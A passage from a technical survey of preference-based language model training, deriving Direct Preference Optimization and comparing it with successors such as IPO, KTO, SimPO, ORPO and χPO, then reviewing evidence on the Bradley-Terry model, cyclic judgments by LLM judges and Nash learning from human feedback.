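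$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The reward is β times a log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

Nobody can compute that last term. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses that are 100 tokens long. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels:

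$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The final step puts the network in training, $\pi$, in place of the unknown $\pi^{*}$ and looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. The loss for each pair is then $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$.

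The cancellation works for any formula that depends only on the difference between two scores, including Thurstone's normal curve and the hinge loss. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists the hinge loss as the basis of a similar method, SLiC-HF. The cancellation would fail if the level of the scores also mattered, for example, if annotators chose more carelessly between two bad answers than between two good ones. Rafailov and colleagues also derived a version for rankings of several responses, based on Luce's formula.

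The log-ratio in DPO's loss comes from the KL penalty, and a different penalty would produce a different function. The logistic curve and the KL divergence are therefore one workable combination among several, but DPO does need some penalty. Setting β to zero makes its loss the same for every policy, so the model learns nothing, whereas RLHF can still train a model with β at zero, as Gao and colleagues did.

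Rafailov and colleagues also proved that replacing the reward model with a log-ratio does not limit which preferences DPO can express. Two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy. Every family of such rewards contains exactly one that can be written as β times a log-ratio. The proof assumes that the reference policy gives every response some probability and that the policy can represent any distribution, which no real network can do.

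### The loss for one pair

For example, a reference policy might give the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected response −38, and training might change these to −38 and −41. The log-ratios are then +2 and −3, and their difference, $h$, is 5. At β = 0.1, the trained policy predicts that an annotator will prefer the chosen response with probability $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$, and the loss is 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was 0.69. At β = 0.5, the same trained policy would predict a probability of 0.92, and the loss would be 0.08.

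With a smaller β, the policy must drift further from the reference model to express the same preference. Predicting a 73% preference at β = 0.1 requires a gap of 10 nats, so DPO's target amplification is the same as RLHF's.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. In the example at β = 0.1, the weight has fallen from 0.05 at the start to 0.038. Rafailov and colleagues reported that a simpler method without this weight could make the language model degenerate. This result supports a loss that pushes less on pairs the model has already learned, but it doesn't favor the logistic curve over the normal curve or the hinge loss, which have the same property.

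The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If the policy instead gave the two responses log-probabilities of −42 and −45, the log-ratios would be −2 and −7 and the loss would again be 0.47, but the policy would now be less likely than the reference to write the preferred response. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) cites several studies from 2024 that found such declines in practice. The lost probability has to go to other responses, about which the pair contains no information.

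### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. The most controlled task was to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward and labeled six pairs of continuations for each of 25,000 prompts. The researchers trained GPT-2 Large in 22 runs with several methods and settings, then plotted the reward against the KL divergence from the reference policy. At every level of divergence, DPO reached a higher reward than RLHF with PPO, even when PPO could use the classifier's scores directly.

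Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57% of the time, with each method at its best sampling temperature. In a smaller study, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 comparisons. Training on the chosen summaries alone gave no significant improvement over the starting model, so the rejected ones evidently helped. When the same models summarized news articles, DPO's summaries won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO's won 26%.

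The third task was dialogue, using 170,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and a 2.8-billion-parameter model. DPO did about as well as generating 128 responses and letting a reward model pick the best, a method that takes far more computation per answer. The comparison with PPO was weak on this task because the researchers used a PPO-trained model that others had published, and could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base model.

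The DPO paper used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for the Reddit summaries. In the sentiment task it also tried 0.05, 1 and 5. It reported that β was not meaningfully tuned for summarization, so DPO might do better still. The default of 0.1 thus worked well enough, and it is five times InstructGPT's value.

These results were good evidence that DPO could pursue RLHF's objective with less computation. They provided little evidence about the objective itself, because DPO and PPO both used the logistic model and the KL penalty. DPO also did well in the sentiment experiment even though Bradley-Terry was the wrong model for the labels, which came from a classifier that always chose the more positive text. Bradley-Terry had also been the wrong model for the simulated labels in the Atari experiments.

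### When one response always wins

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argued that the logistic model and the KL penalty can work against each other. They wrote a more general objective,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

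where μ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, RLHF and DPO both correspond to $\Psi(q) = \log \frac{q}{1-q}$. This function puts great weight on preferences that are already nearly unanimous. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the objective, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31.

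If annotators always prefer response A to response B, no finite scores can fit their preferences, because the logistic curve reaches 100% only when the gap between the scores is infinite. The DPO loss, $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$, therefore keeps falling as $h$ grows and never reaches a minimum. The policy it leads toward never writes B, whether β is 0.1, 1 or 100, because the KL penalty, though still in the formula, cannot offset an infinitely strong preference.

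Annotators rarely all agree, but their disagreement often doesn't show in datasets because most pairs get only one label. Even if 80% of people would choose A, a single label records a 100% win for one side. With three labels per pair, all three would favor A about half the time.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues thought standard RLHF was safer because its reward model never fits the data perfectly. Regularization keeps the scores finite, so β can limit how far the policy moves from the reference model in the second step. DPO has no separate reward model and so loses this protection. They acknowledged that early stopping can restore some of it. A language model also shares its weights across all prompts, so it can't push the score gap for each pair to infinity independently. Their argument therefore describes the result of continued training, and a particular run may end some way short of it.

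Their experiments used no language models. In one, they trained a policy to choose among three actions, using one comparison of each pair. One action won both of its comparisons. After 18,000 steps, the policy trained with DPO chose that action practically every time at every β they tried.

### A straight line instead of a logistic curve

As a remedy, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues set $\Psi(q) = q$. A response's reward is then its average chance of beating a response from the dataset, which can't exceed 1. They called the method identity preference optimization (IPO) and showed that it, too, needs no reward model. Its loss for one pair is

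$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

At β = 0.1, the target is a gap of 5 nats. The policy in the earlier example already has that gap, so IPO would not change it, while DPO would keep widening the gap. If the gap grew to 8 nats, IPO would shrink it back toward 5. When A always beats B and the reference policy finds them equally likely, IPO's optimal policy produces A 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10, so β again controls how far the policy moves from the reference.

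For a pair on which annotators disagree, the two methods aim for different gaps. If these are the only two responses and a share $p$ of annotators prefers A, the ideal gaps are

$$h_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad h_{\text{IPO}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(p - \frac{1}{2}\Big).$$

At β = 0.1 and $p$ = 80%, DPO's target is 13.9 nats and IPO's is 3. At $p$ = 99%, the targets are 46 and 4.9. IPO in effect replaces the logistic curve with a straight line, which was already among the alternatives in McFadden's 1976 survey. The same β permits much less drift under IPO, so comparing the two methods at the same β is unfair.

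IPO drops the Bradley-Terry model but keeps the KL penalty and the single-number reward. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) shows this by writing IPO as ordinary KL-penalized RLHF with a different reward. That reward is still one number per response, so, like a Bradley-Terry score, it can't represent cyclic preferences. It also depends on the other responses in the dataset. A mediocre response scores well if most of the others are worse, whereas its true Bradley-Terry score would be the same whatever it was compared with.

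IPO can also use new responses that the policy generates during training. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) recommends this online version as one way to avoid the Bradley-Terry model, but leaves the idea to future work.

### KTO, SimPO, ORPO and chi-squared preference optimization

Other successors changed the data or the penalty. *KTO* (2024) dispenses with pairs and needs only responses labeled good or bad. Its initials stand for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the psychologists' prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. The loss for a good response is

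$$\lambda_{+}\Big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\log u - z_0)\big)\Big], \qquad u = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the reference policy. For a bad response, $\log u$ and $z_0$ swap signs. A separate weight, $\lambda_{-}$, lets developers make losses count more than gains.

KTO uses the logistic function to describe how the value of a gain levels off, rather than how often people choose one response over another. The DPO loss grows without limit when a label contradicts the model, but KTO's loss can't exceed its weight λ, so a label that strongly contradicts the model has almost no influence. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had also tried to limit the influence of such labels by assuming that 10% of answers were random.

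Simple preference optimization (SimPO) keeps the pairs but removes the reference policy. It scores a response by the average log-probability of its tokens, which I will write as $s$ below in the table, and its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(s_w - s_l) - \gamma\big).$$

According to Raheja and Pochhi, dividing by length addresses the tendency to favor long answers. If the chosen response in the earlier example has 20 tokens and the rejected one 25, their log-probabilities of −38 and −41 average −1.90 and −1.64 per token. SimPO therefore still ranks the rejected response higher, although DPO already orders the pair more or less correctly. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the SimPO loss is 1.33.

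SimPO's margin γ requires the chosen response to outscore the rejected one by a set amount. With this margin, the formula no longer gives proper choice probabilities. If two responses have equal scores and γ is 0.5, the formula gives each a 38% chance of being preferred, which adds up to only 76%. SimPO therefore keeps the logistic loss but not the logistic model of choice, so it is not strictly a Bradley-Terry method, although it is usually classed as one.

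Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) also needs no reference policy, and it merges preference training with supervised fine-tuning. Its loss adds a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response to a logistic loss on the difference in log-odds between the chosen and rejected responses. The odds are $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The imitation term also counters the tendency of both responses' probabilities to fall together, because it directly trains the model to make the chosen response more likely.

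Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, took the opposite approach and strengthened the penalty. They argued that the KL divergence grows too slowly to keep the policy away from responses that are rare in the data, where the learned reward is unreliable. If the reference policy writes a response once in a million times and the new policy writes it half the time, the KL divergence is only about 6.2 nats, so the penalty is 0.62 points at β = 0.1. If the learned reward for that response is two points too high, the error adds one point to the average learned reward, which is more than the penalty.

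The chi-squared divergence, $\frac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[(u-1)^2]$, depends on the probability ratio $u$ itself instead of its logarithm. In this example the divergence is about 125,000. Huang and colleagues used a mixture of the chi-squared and KL divergences. With a pure chi-squared penalty, the best policy may give some responses zero probability, and DPO's method of solving for the reward then fails. The KL term prevents this. With the mixed penalty, $u + \log u$ replaces $\log u$ in the DPO loss.

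In the earlier example, the chosen response's ratio is $e^{2}$, or 7.4, and the rejected one's is 0.05. At β = 0.1, the new loss, χPO, predicts that the chosen response wins 77% of the time, while DPO predicts 62%, so the policy needs to move less to express the same preference. If both responses became less likely, as in the −42 and −45 case, χPO would predict only 63%. Unlike DPO, it favors making the chosen response more likely over making both less likely.

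Huang and colleagues proved that, if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the amount of data χPO needs to compete with a given policy depends on how well the dataset covers that policy's responses, not on how well it covers every policy one might have trained. They also showed that adding an imitation term to DPO does not provide this guarantee. No method can provide it for general preferences, which may include cycles, they proved, so their case against the default KL penalty relies on the default logistic preference model.

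In the table, $u$ is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, $h$ is $\log u$ for the chosen response minus $\log u$ for the rejected one, and $s$ is a response's average log-probability per token.

| Method | Loss | Logistic choice model | KL penalty | One score per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ | Kept | Kept, inside the loss | Kept |
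| IPO | $\big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | Replaced by a straight line | Kept, inside the loss | Kept, as average chance of winning |
| KTO | $\lambda_{+}[1-\sigma(\beta(\log u - z_0))]$ if good; $\lambda_{-}[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - \log u))]$ if bad | Dropped, with the pairs | Altered: KL sets the reference point | Kept |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(s_w - s_l)-\gamma)$ | Altered by a margin | Dropped | Kept |
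| ORPO | Imitation loss $-\,\lambda\log\sigma(\text{difference in log-odds})$ | Kept, with log-odds as scores | Dropped; imitation restrains the policy | Kept |
| χPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta[(u_w+\log u_w)-(u_l+\log u_l)]\big)$ | Kept | Strengthened with chi-squared | Kept |

Every method in the table gives each response one score. SimPO and ORPO show that training on preference pairs can work without a reference policy, so the KL penalty is optional here too. But all the methods need a target gap, a bounded loss, an imitation term or early stopping to keep the scores from growing indefinitely.

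### Many policies with the same loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* claims that minimizing the DPO loss gives the same policy as maximizing the RLHF objective. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, a 2025 critique, disputes this. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't always have a unique best fit, so the DPO loss can have several minimizers, only one of which maximizes the RLHF objective.

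If a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and annotators have compared only A and B, the DPO loss determines the ratio of A's probability to B's but does not constrain C's probability. A policy that writes C 1% of the time can have the same loss as one that writes it 90% of the time. Real datasets often have just two responses per prompt, out of an astronomical number of possible ones. In RLHF, if the policy starts writing C, the reward model scores C and the KL penalty applies to it. DPO has no such check, so C's probability depends on the starting point and on how the network generalizes.

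The paper proposes an energy-based preference model, which always has a unique best fit, and derives from it a training objective called energy preference alignment. Models trained with this objective consistently scored better than those trained with DPO on open benchmarks. These results support the method as a whole but don't establish that the unique best fit caused the improvement.

The missing comparisons also matter more here than the logistic curve. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already used nearly the same three-response example to show that IPO's loss can have infinitely many minimizers, even though IPO doesn't use a logistic curve, so replacing the curve would not solve the problem by itself. Comparing more responses would help, as would penalizing drift on responses the policy generates. Raheja and Pochhi describe a hybrid method that takes the second approach by adding to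 the DPO loss a KL penalty on newly generated responses.

### When the network cannot express the reward

Gopalan and colleagues argue that DPO can fail even if the Bradley-Terry model is true, the number of comparisons is unlimited and training finds the exact minimum. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it cannot represent every distribution over them, and the log-ratios it can produce may not include the true reward. In that sense DPO is misspecified because of the policy's limits, not because of the model of human choice.

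The example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and writes the responses with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At the start, θ is zero and all three are equally likely. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, so the policy can't make both A and B more likely than C, even though both have higher rewards.

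If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO mainly fits those. A's reward is one point higher than C's, so at β = 1 the loss is lowest when θ is about 1. The policy then produces A 67% of the time and B, the best response, only 9%. The average reward falls from 1 before training to 0.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ, because making B more likely raises the average reward. DPO would also lower θ if most of the comparisons were between A and B. The result therefore depends on which pairs the annotators happened to be given, even though every label was sound.

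In the three-response example, DPO fails even though the reference policy covers every response equally, so coverage is not sufficient for DPO to work, contrary to a common view. Raheja and Pochhi report a 2024 theorem by Song and colleagues, under which methods such as DPO need data that cover every response a policy might write, whereas online reinforcement learning needs only good coverage of the best policy.

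Gopalan and colleagues proposed a fix called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable offset to the score of each response in the dataset, so that the scores can fit the labels without distorting the policy. A penalty restricts the offsets to values that would not change the RLHF solution, at least for small moves away from the reference policy. The theory requires a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference policy, and is only approximate at the β values people usually use.

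### Does the choice of loss matter?

Experiments on language models suggest that the choice of loss can matter, but often less than the choice of data. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 13-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2 separately on 14 preference datasets. The model's average benchmark score was 56.8 before this training. Afterwards it ranged from 51.5, with votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, to 61.0, with UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset in which a model had rated several aspects of each answer.

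They then compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, using the same starting model and preference data. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It was 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. A better dataset could thus raise scores several times as much as a better algorithm. Larger or better-trained reward models clearly improved PPO's results only in mathematics.

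This careful comparison measures the value of a separate reward model and fresh responses. It does not measure the value of another link function, because DPO and PPO share the logistic loss and the KL penalty. The datasets also ranged from fewer than 7,000 examples to 500,000, so the range of scores reflects quantity as well as quality.

Gopalan and colleagues compared DPO with losses that differ more in form. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with each loss and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They trained on UltraFeedback in one condition and on questions from the test's subject matter in the other, keeping a fifth of those questions for evaluation.

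| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro questions | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 52.0% |

Switching to relevant data improved DPO's score by almost 20 points, more than changing the loss ever did. The choice of loss mattered most when the training data did not match the test, and in that case AuxDPO scored 12 points higher than DPO. IPO's advantage over DPO nearly disappeared when the data did match, and in several other tests on smaller models IPO did worse than DPO. These results don't support a general preference for a straight line over a logistic curve. AuxDPO did consistently well, but its inventors ran the comparison, and people tend to tune a new method more carefully than its rivals.

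*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) offers an explanation for why the choice of objective often matters less than expected. It classifies methods by whether they directly optimize the policy's win rate, the probability that its responses are preferred to those from another source. RLHF does so after stretching the probabilities with a logarithmic function, as in Gheshlaghi Azar's analysis. If the Bradley-Terry model is true and there is no KL penalty, every increasing function leads to the same best policy. The choice of function therefore matters only because of the penalty or because people's choices don't fit the model. Later experiments tested this directly.

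In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, how well training optimized its objective predicted performance better than the choice of objective did. Methods that target the win rate directly have better theoretical properties but proved hard to optimize, so they did worse than the theory would suggest. DPO is easier to optimize, but a lower DPO loss doesn't always mean a higher win rate. Training may raise the preferred response relative to the rejected one in the dataset while moving probability to a worse response outside it. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing among saved versions of a DPO model by win rate instead of loss, and running the win-rate methods with several random seeds.

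The setting of β can matter as much as the form of the loss. DPO's derivation requires one β and one reference policy for the whole run. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) relaxed this with ε-DPO, which adjusts β for each pair. The method estimates how the policy would rank the two responses if β were slightly higher or lower. It does this by mixing the outputs of the current and reference policies, which DPO computes anyway. It then raises or lowers β for that pair if doing so would separate the responses more clearly.

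On three chatbot benchmarks, ε-DPO outperformed most of the methods that change the loss, in a comparison that included IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO. Its inventors ran this comparison too. Still, the method keeps the logistic formula and the reference policy, so better control of the original loss may have been enough to get much of the improvement that others had sought from new losses.

This evidence has not displaced the original premises. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) still describes Bradley-Terry as the common model of preference data and the KL-penalized reward as the goal of RLHF, and derives DPO from the two.

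## Tests of the logistic preference model, 2022–2026

Several of the losses that followed DPO altered or dropped the logistic model, but the experiments on them mostly measured the quality of the trained language model rather than whether the formula describes how people choose. Critics who call the Bradley-Terry model wrong can mean three things. One is that the curve has the wrong shape, so that a response scoring one point higher wins some share of judgments other than the predicted 73%. Another is that no consistent scores exist, because annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The third is that the model merges many people, each of them consistent, into a single judge who resembles none of them. A better curve would not help with cycles, and a model that can represent cycles may still hide disagreement between people.

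### The shape of the curve

Ranking chatbots is close to the task Bradley and Terry designed their model for. Chatbot Arena data published in 2024 covered 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a reward model's training data, each response usually appears in only one comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the same formula works there because a reward model computes all the scores from a shared representation of the text. One comparison therefore also carries information about similar responses. They proved that, with enough comparisons, a suitable network's scores approach the true ones, apart from an added constant. The proof assumes that annotators' choices follow the logistic curve, which is the point in dispute.

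Sun and colleagues then argued that developers may not need the right curve. A developer who generates many responses and keeps the best one only needs a reward model that ranks them correctly. They call this property order consistency. For any two responses, the learned reward $\hat r$ and the true reward $r$ must agree on which is better:

$$\big(\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2)\big)\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big) > 0.$$

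Any increasing transformation of the true reward meets this condition. They also proved that a reward model which agrees with fallible annotators often enough will usually agree with the true order. The proof assumes that annotators are more reliable when the gap in quality is larger, as they are under both the logistic and the normal curve.

One alternative to the logistic preference model is to train an ordinary classifier on individual responses instead of pairs. The classifier predicts whether the annotator chose or rejected each response, and the log-odds of "chosen" serve as the reward. Developers can use any standard classifier, including ensembles of decision trees.

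Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry reward models in more than 12,000 runs. Three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and a fine-tuned version of each, answered prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. A public reward model served as the true reward and labeled the pairs, with deliberate errors that were more common when two responses had similar scores. The overall error rate ranged from 5% to 38%. Each newly trained reward model then picked the response it scored highest out of 500 for every test prompt. The classifiers generally picked better responses, and their performance fell less as label errors increased, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

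The simulated annotators chose the better response with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap in true reward and β here sets how reliable the annotators are. The logistic curve was therefore exactly right, up to a scale factor, so the experiment can't show whether people follow it. It does show that a method with no model of choice can beat the correct model when data are limited and noisy. This may not hold for full-sized reward models, because the experiment used small networks and decision trees with default settings and a fixed representation of the text. The more direct evidence about people is still Anthropic's 2022 calibration check, in which the logistic curve matched average choices well, though the normal curve would probably have matched them too.

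Order consistency is enough for picking the best of N responses, but the argument for it is weaker for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses equal probability and the penalty coefficient is 1. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy produces the top-scoring response 67% of the time. Raising the top score to 4 keeps the order the same but increases that share to 94%.

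Changing which responses the simulated annotators compared also brought substantial gains. Two responses from the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes them hard to label correctly. In an idealized calculation by Sun and colleagues, annotators label 67% of such pairs correctly, and 78% if the scores are spread twice as widely. Pairing responses to different prompts similarly widens the gaps between scores. A reward model can label these pairs easily, but a person might struggle to compare a good poem with a good answer about taxes.

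### Comparisons and ratings of the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia, 2024) used human labels to compare Bradley-Terry models with regression models, which predict a rating and make no assumption about how people choose. Earlier comparisons had used different data for the two methods. Here, annotators rated each of two responses to a prompt on a five-point scale, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people judged most pairs, and 6,766 pairs went into training. Every reward model started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct.

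Wang and colleagues scored the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with one response marked as better and one as worse. The score is the percentage of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, averaged over four categories.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, standard loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin for strength | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry weighted by strength | 92.7 |
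| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regression, then standard Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The standard loss tied for last, but its logistic curve doesn't seem to be the reason. The weighted version uses the same curve and removed most of the gap to regression. It multiplies each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 depending on how strongly the annotators preferred the winner, which the standard loss ignores. Wang and colleagues concluded that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters less than using everything the annotators recorded. Ratings lose information too. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This probably explains why the combined method did best.

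The differences almost disappeared when the researchers trained policies directly on the pairs. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers, DPO scored 52.8 with the standard loss, 52.6 with the margin loss and 52.9 with the weighted loss. Online reinforcement learning with their best reward model scored 85.0, a much larger improvement than any change of loss produced in this experiment.

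### Summed reward or regret

Besides choosing a curve, someone has to say what the scores measure. Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 that people judge a video clip by the total reward the agent earns in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. If nothing in the task happens by chance, the regret of a clip is

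$$V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent could still earn from state $s$.

Suppose a delivery van loses one point per step and is four steps from its destination. In one clip it drives two steps toward the destination, and in another it drives two steps away. The total reward is −2 in both, so the standard model predicts an even split. The regret is 0 in the first clip and 4 in the second, because the detour adds two steps out and two back. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

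Knox and colleagues recruited people online, taught them the rules of a delivery game of this kind, with rewards expressed in dollars, and asked them to compare clips. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On held-out data, the average loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, where a coin toss would give 0.69. The summed-reward model typically gave 54% probability to the choice a person made, and the regret model gave 57%. The regret model predicted choices better, but both models left most of the variation unexplained. When the researchers learned rewards from these preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal behavior more often with small datasets, and both models succeeded with large ones.

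This test used real people, but it did not test the logistic curve, because both models use it. The test also has limited relevance to language models. The two models make identical predictions when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of a task without chance events, and comparing two complete answers to one prompt is much like that. The difference could matter for one turn of a conversation, where a good clarifying question may not help until later. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when developers assume that people judge by summed reward, but people judge by regret. The developers then learn an advantage, which measures how an action compares with the best one available, and mistake it for a reward.

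Knox and colleagues also proved that preferences based on summed reward don't always determine the goal. In the van example, adding two points to every step doesn't change any prediction about clips of equal length, because both totals rise by the same amount. But the van would then earn a point for each step, so it would do best by never arriving.

### How often judgments form cycles

Some data would rule out every increasing curve. In the earlier example, A beats B and B beats C, each 73% of the time. Any increasing curve then requires A to beat C at least 73% of the time, because A's lead over C is larger than either of the other leads. A true figure of 60% would rule out every model that gives each response one score and uses only the difference between scores. If A beat C less than 50% of the time, the preferences would form a cycle.

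Researchers have measured cycles mainly in language models that act as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had judges compare three models' answers to the same instructions and counted inconsistent verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on the three models, and the rate was highest when all three were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% for every trio. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so by this measure GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent than chance.

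Xu and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5-Turbo often couldn't identify the better answer and favored one because of its position in the prompt. They had already averaged the verdicts from both orders to reduce this bias, and they concluded that the bias contributed to the cycles but was not the only cause. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which looked for cycles in the judgments of Llama 3 models, also varied the order to reduce position bias.

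Later judges were not always more consistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of judgments about long answers, reports transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These rates may not be directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, because the newer study treats a trio as untestable when one answer wins both of its comparisons.

Most of this inconsistency averages out. When Xu and colleagues combined the verdicts on all instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models they ranked, although some win rates were still inconsistent with the Bradley-Terry model. To address this, they compared every model with every other and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results, which raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%.

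There is much less evidence about cyclic preferences in people. Tversky's experiments showed that cycles can occur but not how often, nor do common preference datasets show this. HelpSteer2-Preference has only two responses per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected rankings, which can't contain cycles. To measure how often people's judgments of answers are cyclic, researchers would need the same person to compare all three pairs among three answers, preferably more than once, to distinguish real cycles from mistakes.

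*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model may switch between several coherent rankings, which can also produce a cycle without any confusion. Suppose the model sometimes ranks three items A, B, C and sometimes B, C, A. If it uses the first ranking to compare A with B and the second to compare C with A, it will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

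### Nash learning and general preference models

If preferences are cyclic, there may be no best response, just as there is no best move in rock-paper-scissors. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore replaced the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts which one people will prefer. They then looked for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

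$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. IPO also uses the probability of winning, but it trains against a fixed opponent.

Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with three answers, A, B and C, and three types of people, each of whom has a preference between only one pair of answers. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, B beats A 65% of the time, A beats C 67.5% of the time, and C beats B 67.5% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model scores A slightly higher than the others because A wins the most comparisons overall. A policy that only maximizes this score would always write A, although B usually beats A. The equilibrium policy writes A and B 35% of the time each and C 30% of the time. A small shift in the population can switch the score-maximizing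 policy from always writing A to always writing B, while barely changing the equilibrium.

A KL penalty reduces the contrast. If the reference policy finds the three answers equally likely, RLHF with β = 0.1 would produce a policy that writes A about 45% of the time, C 32% and B 23%. The example also doesn't show that users would be better off with a mixture, because each user still gets a single answer, selected without information about the user's type.

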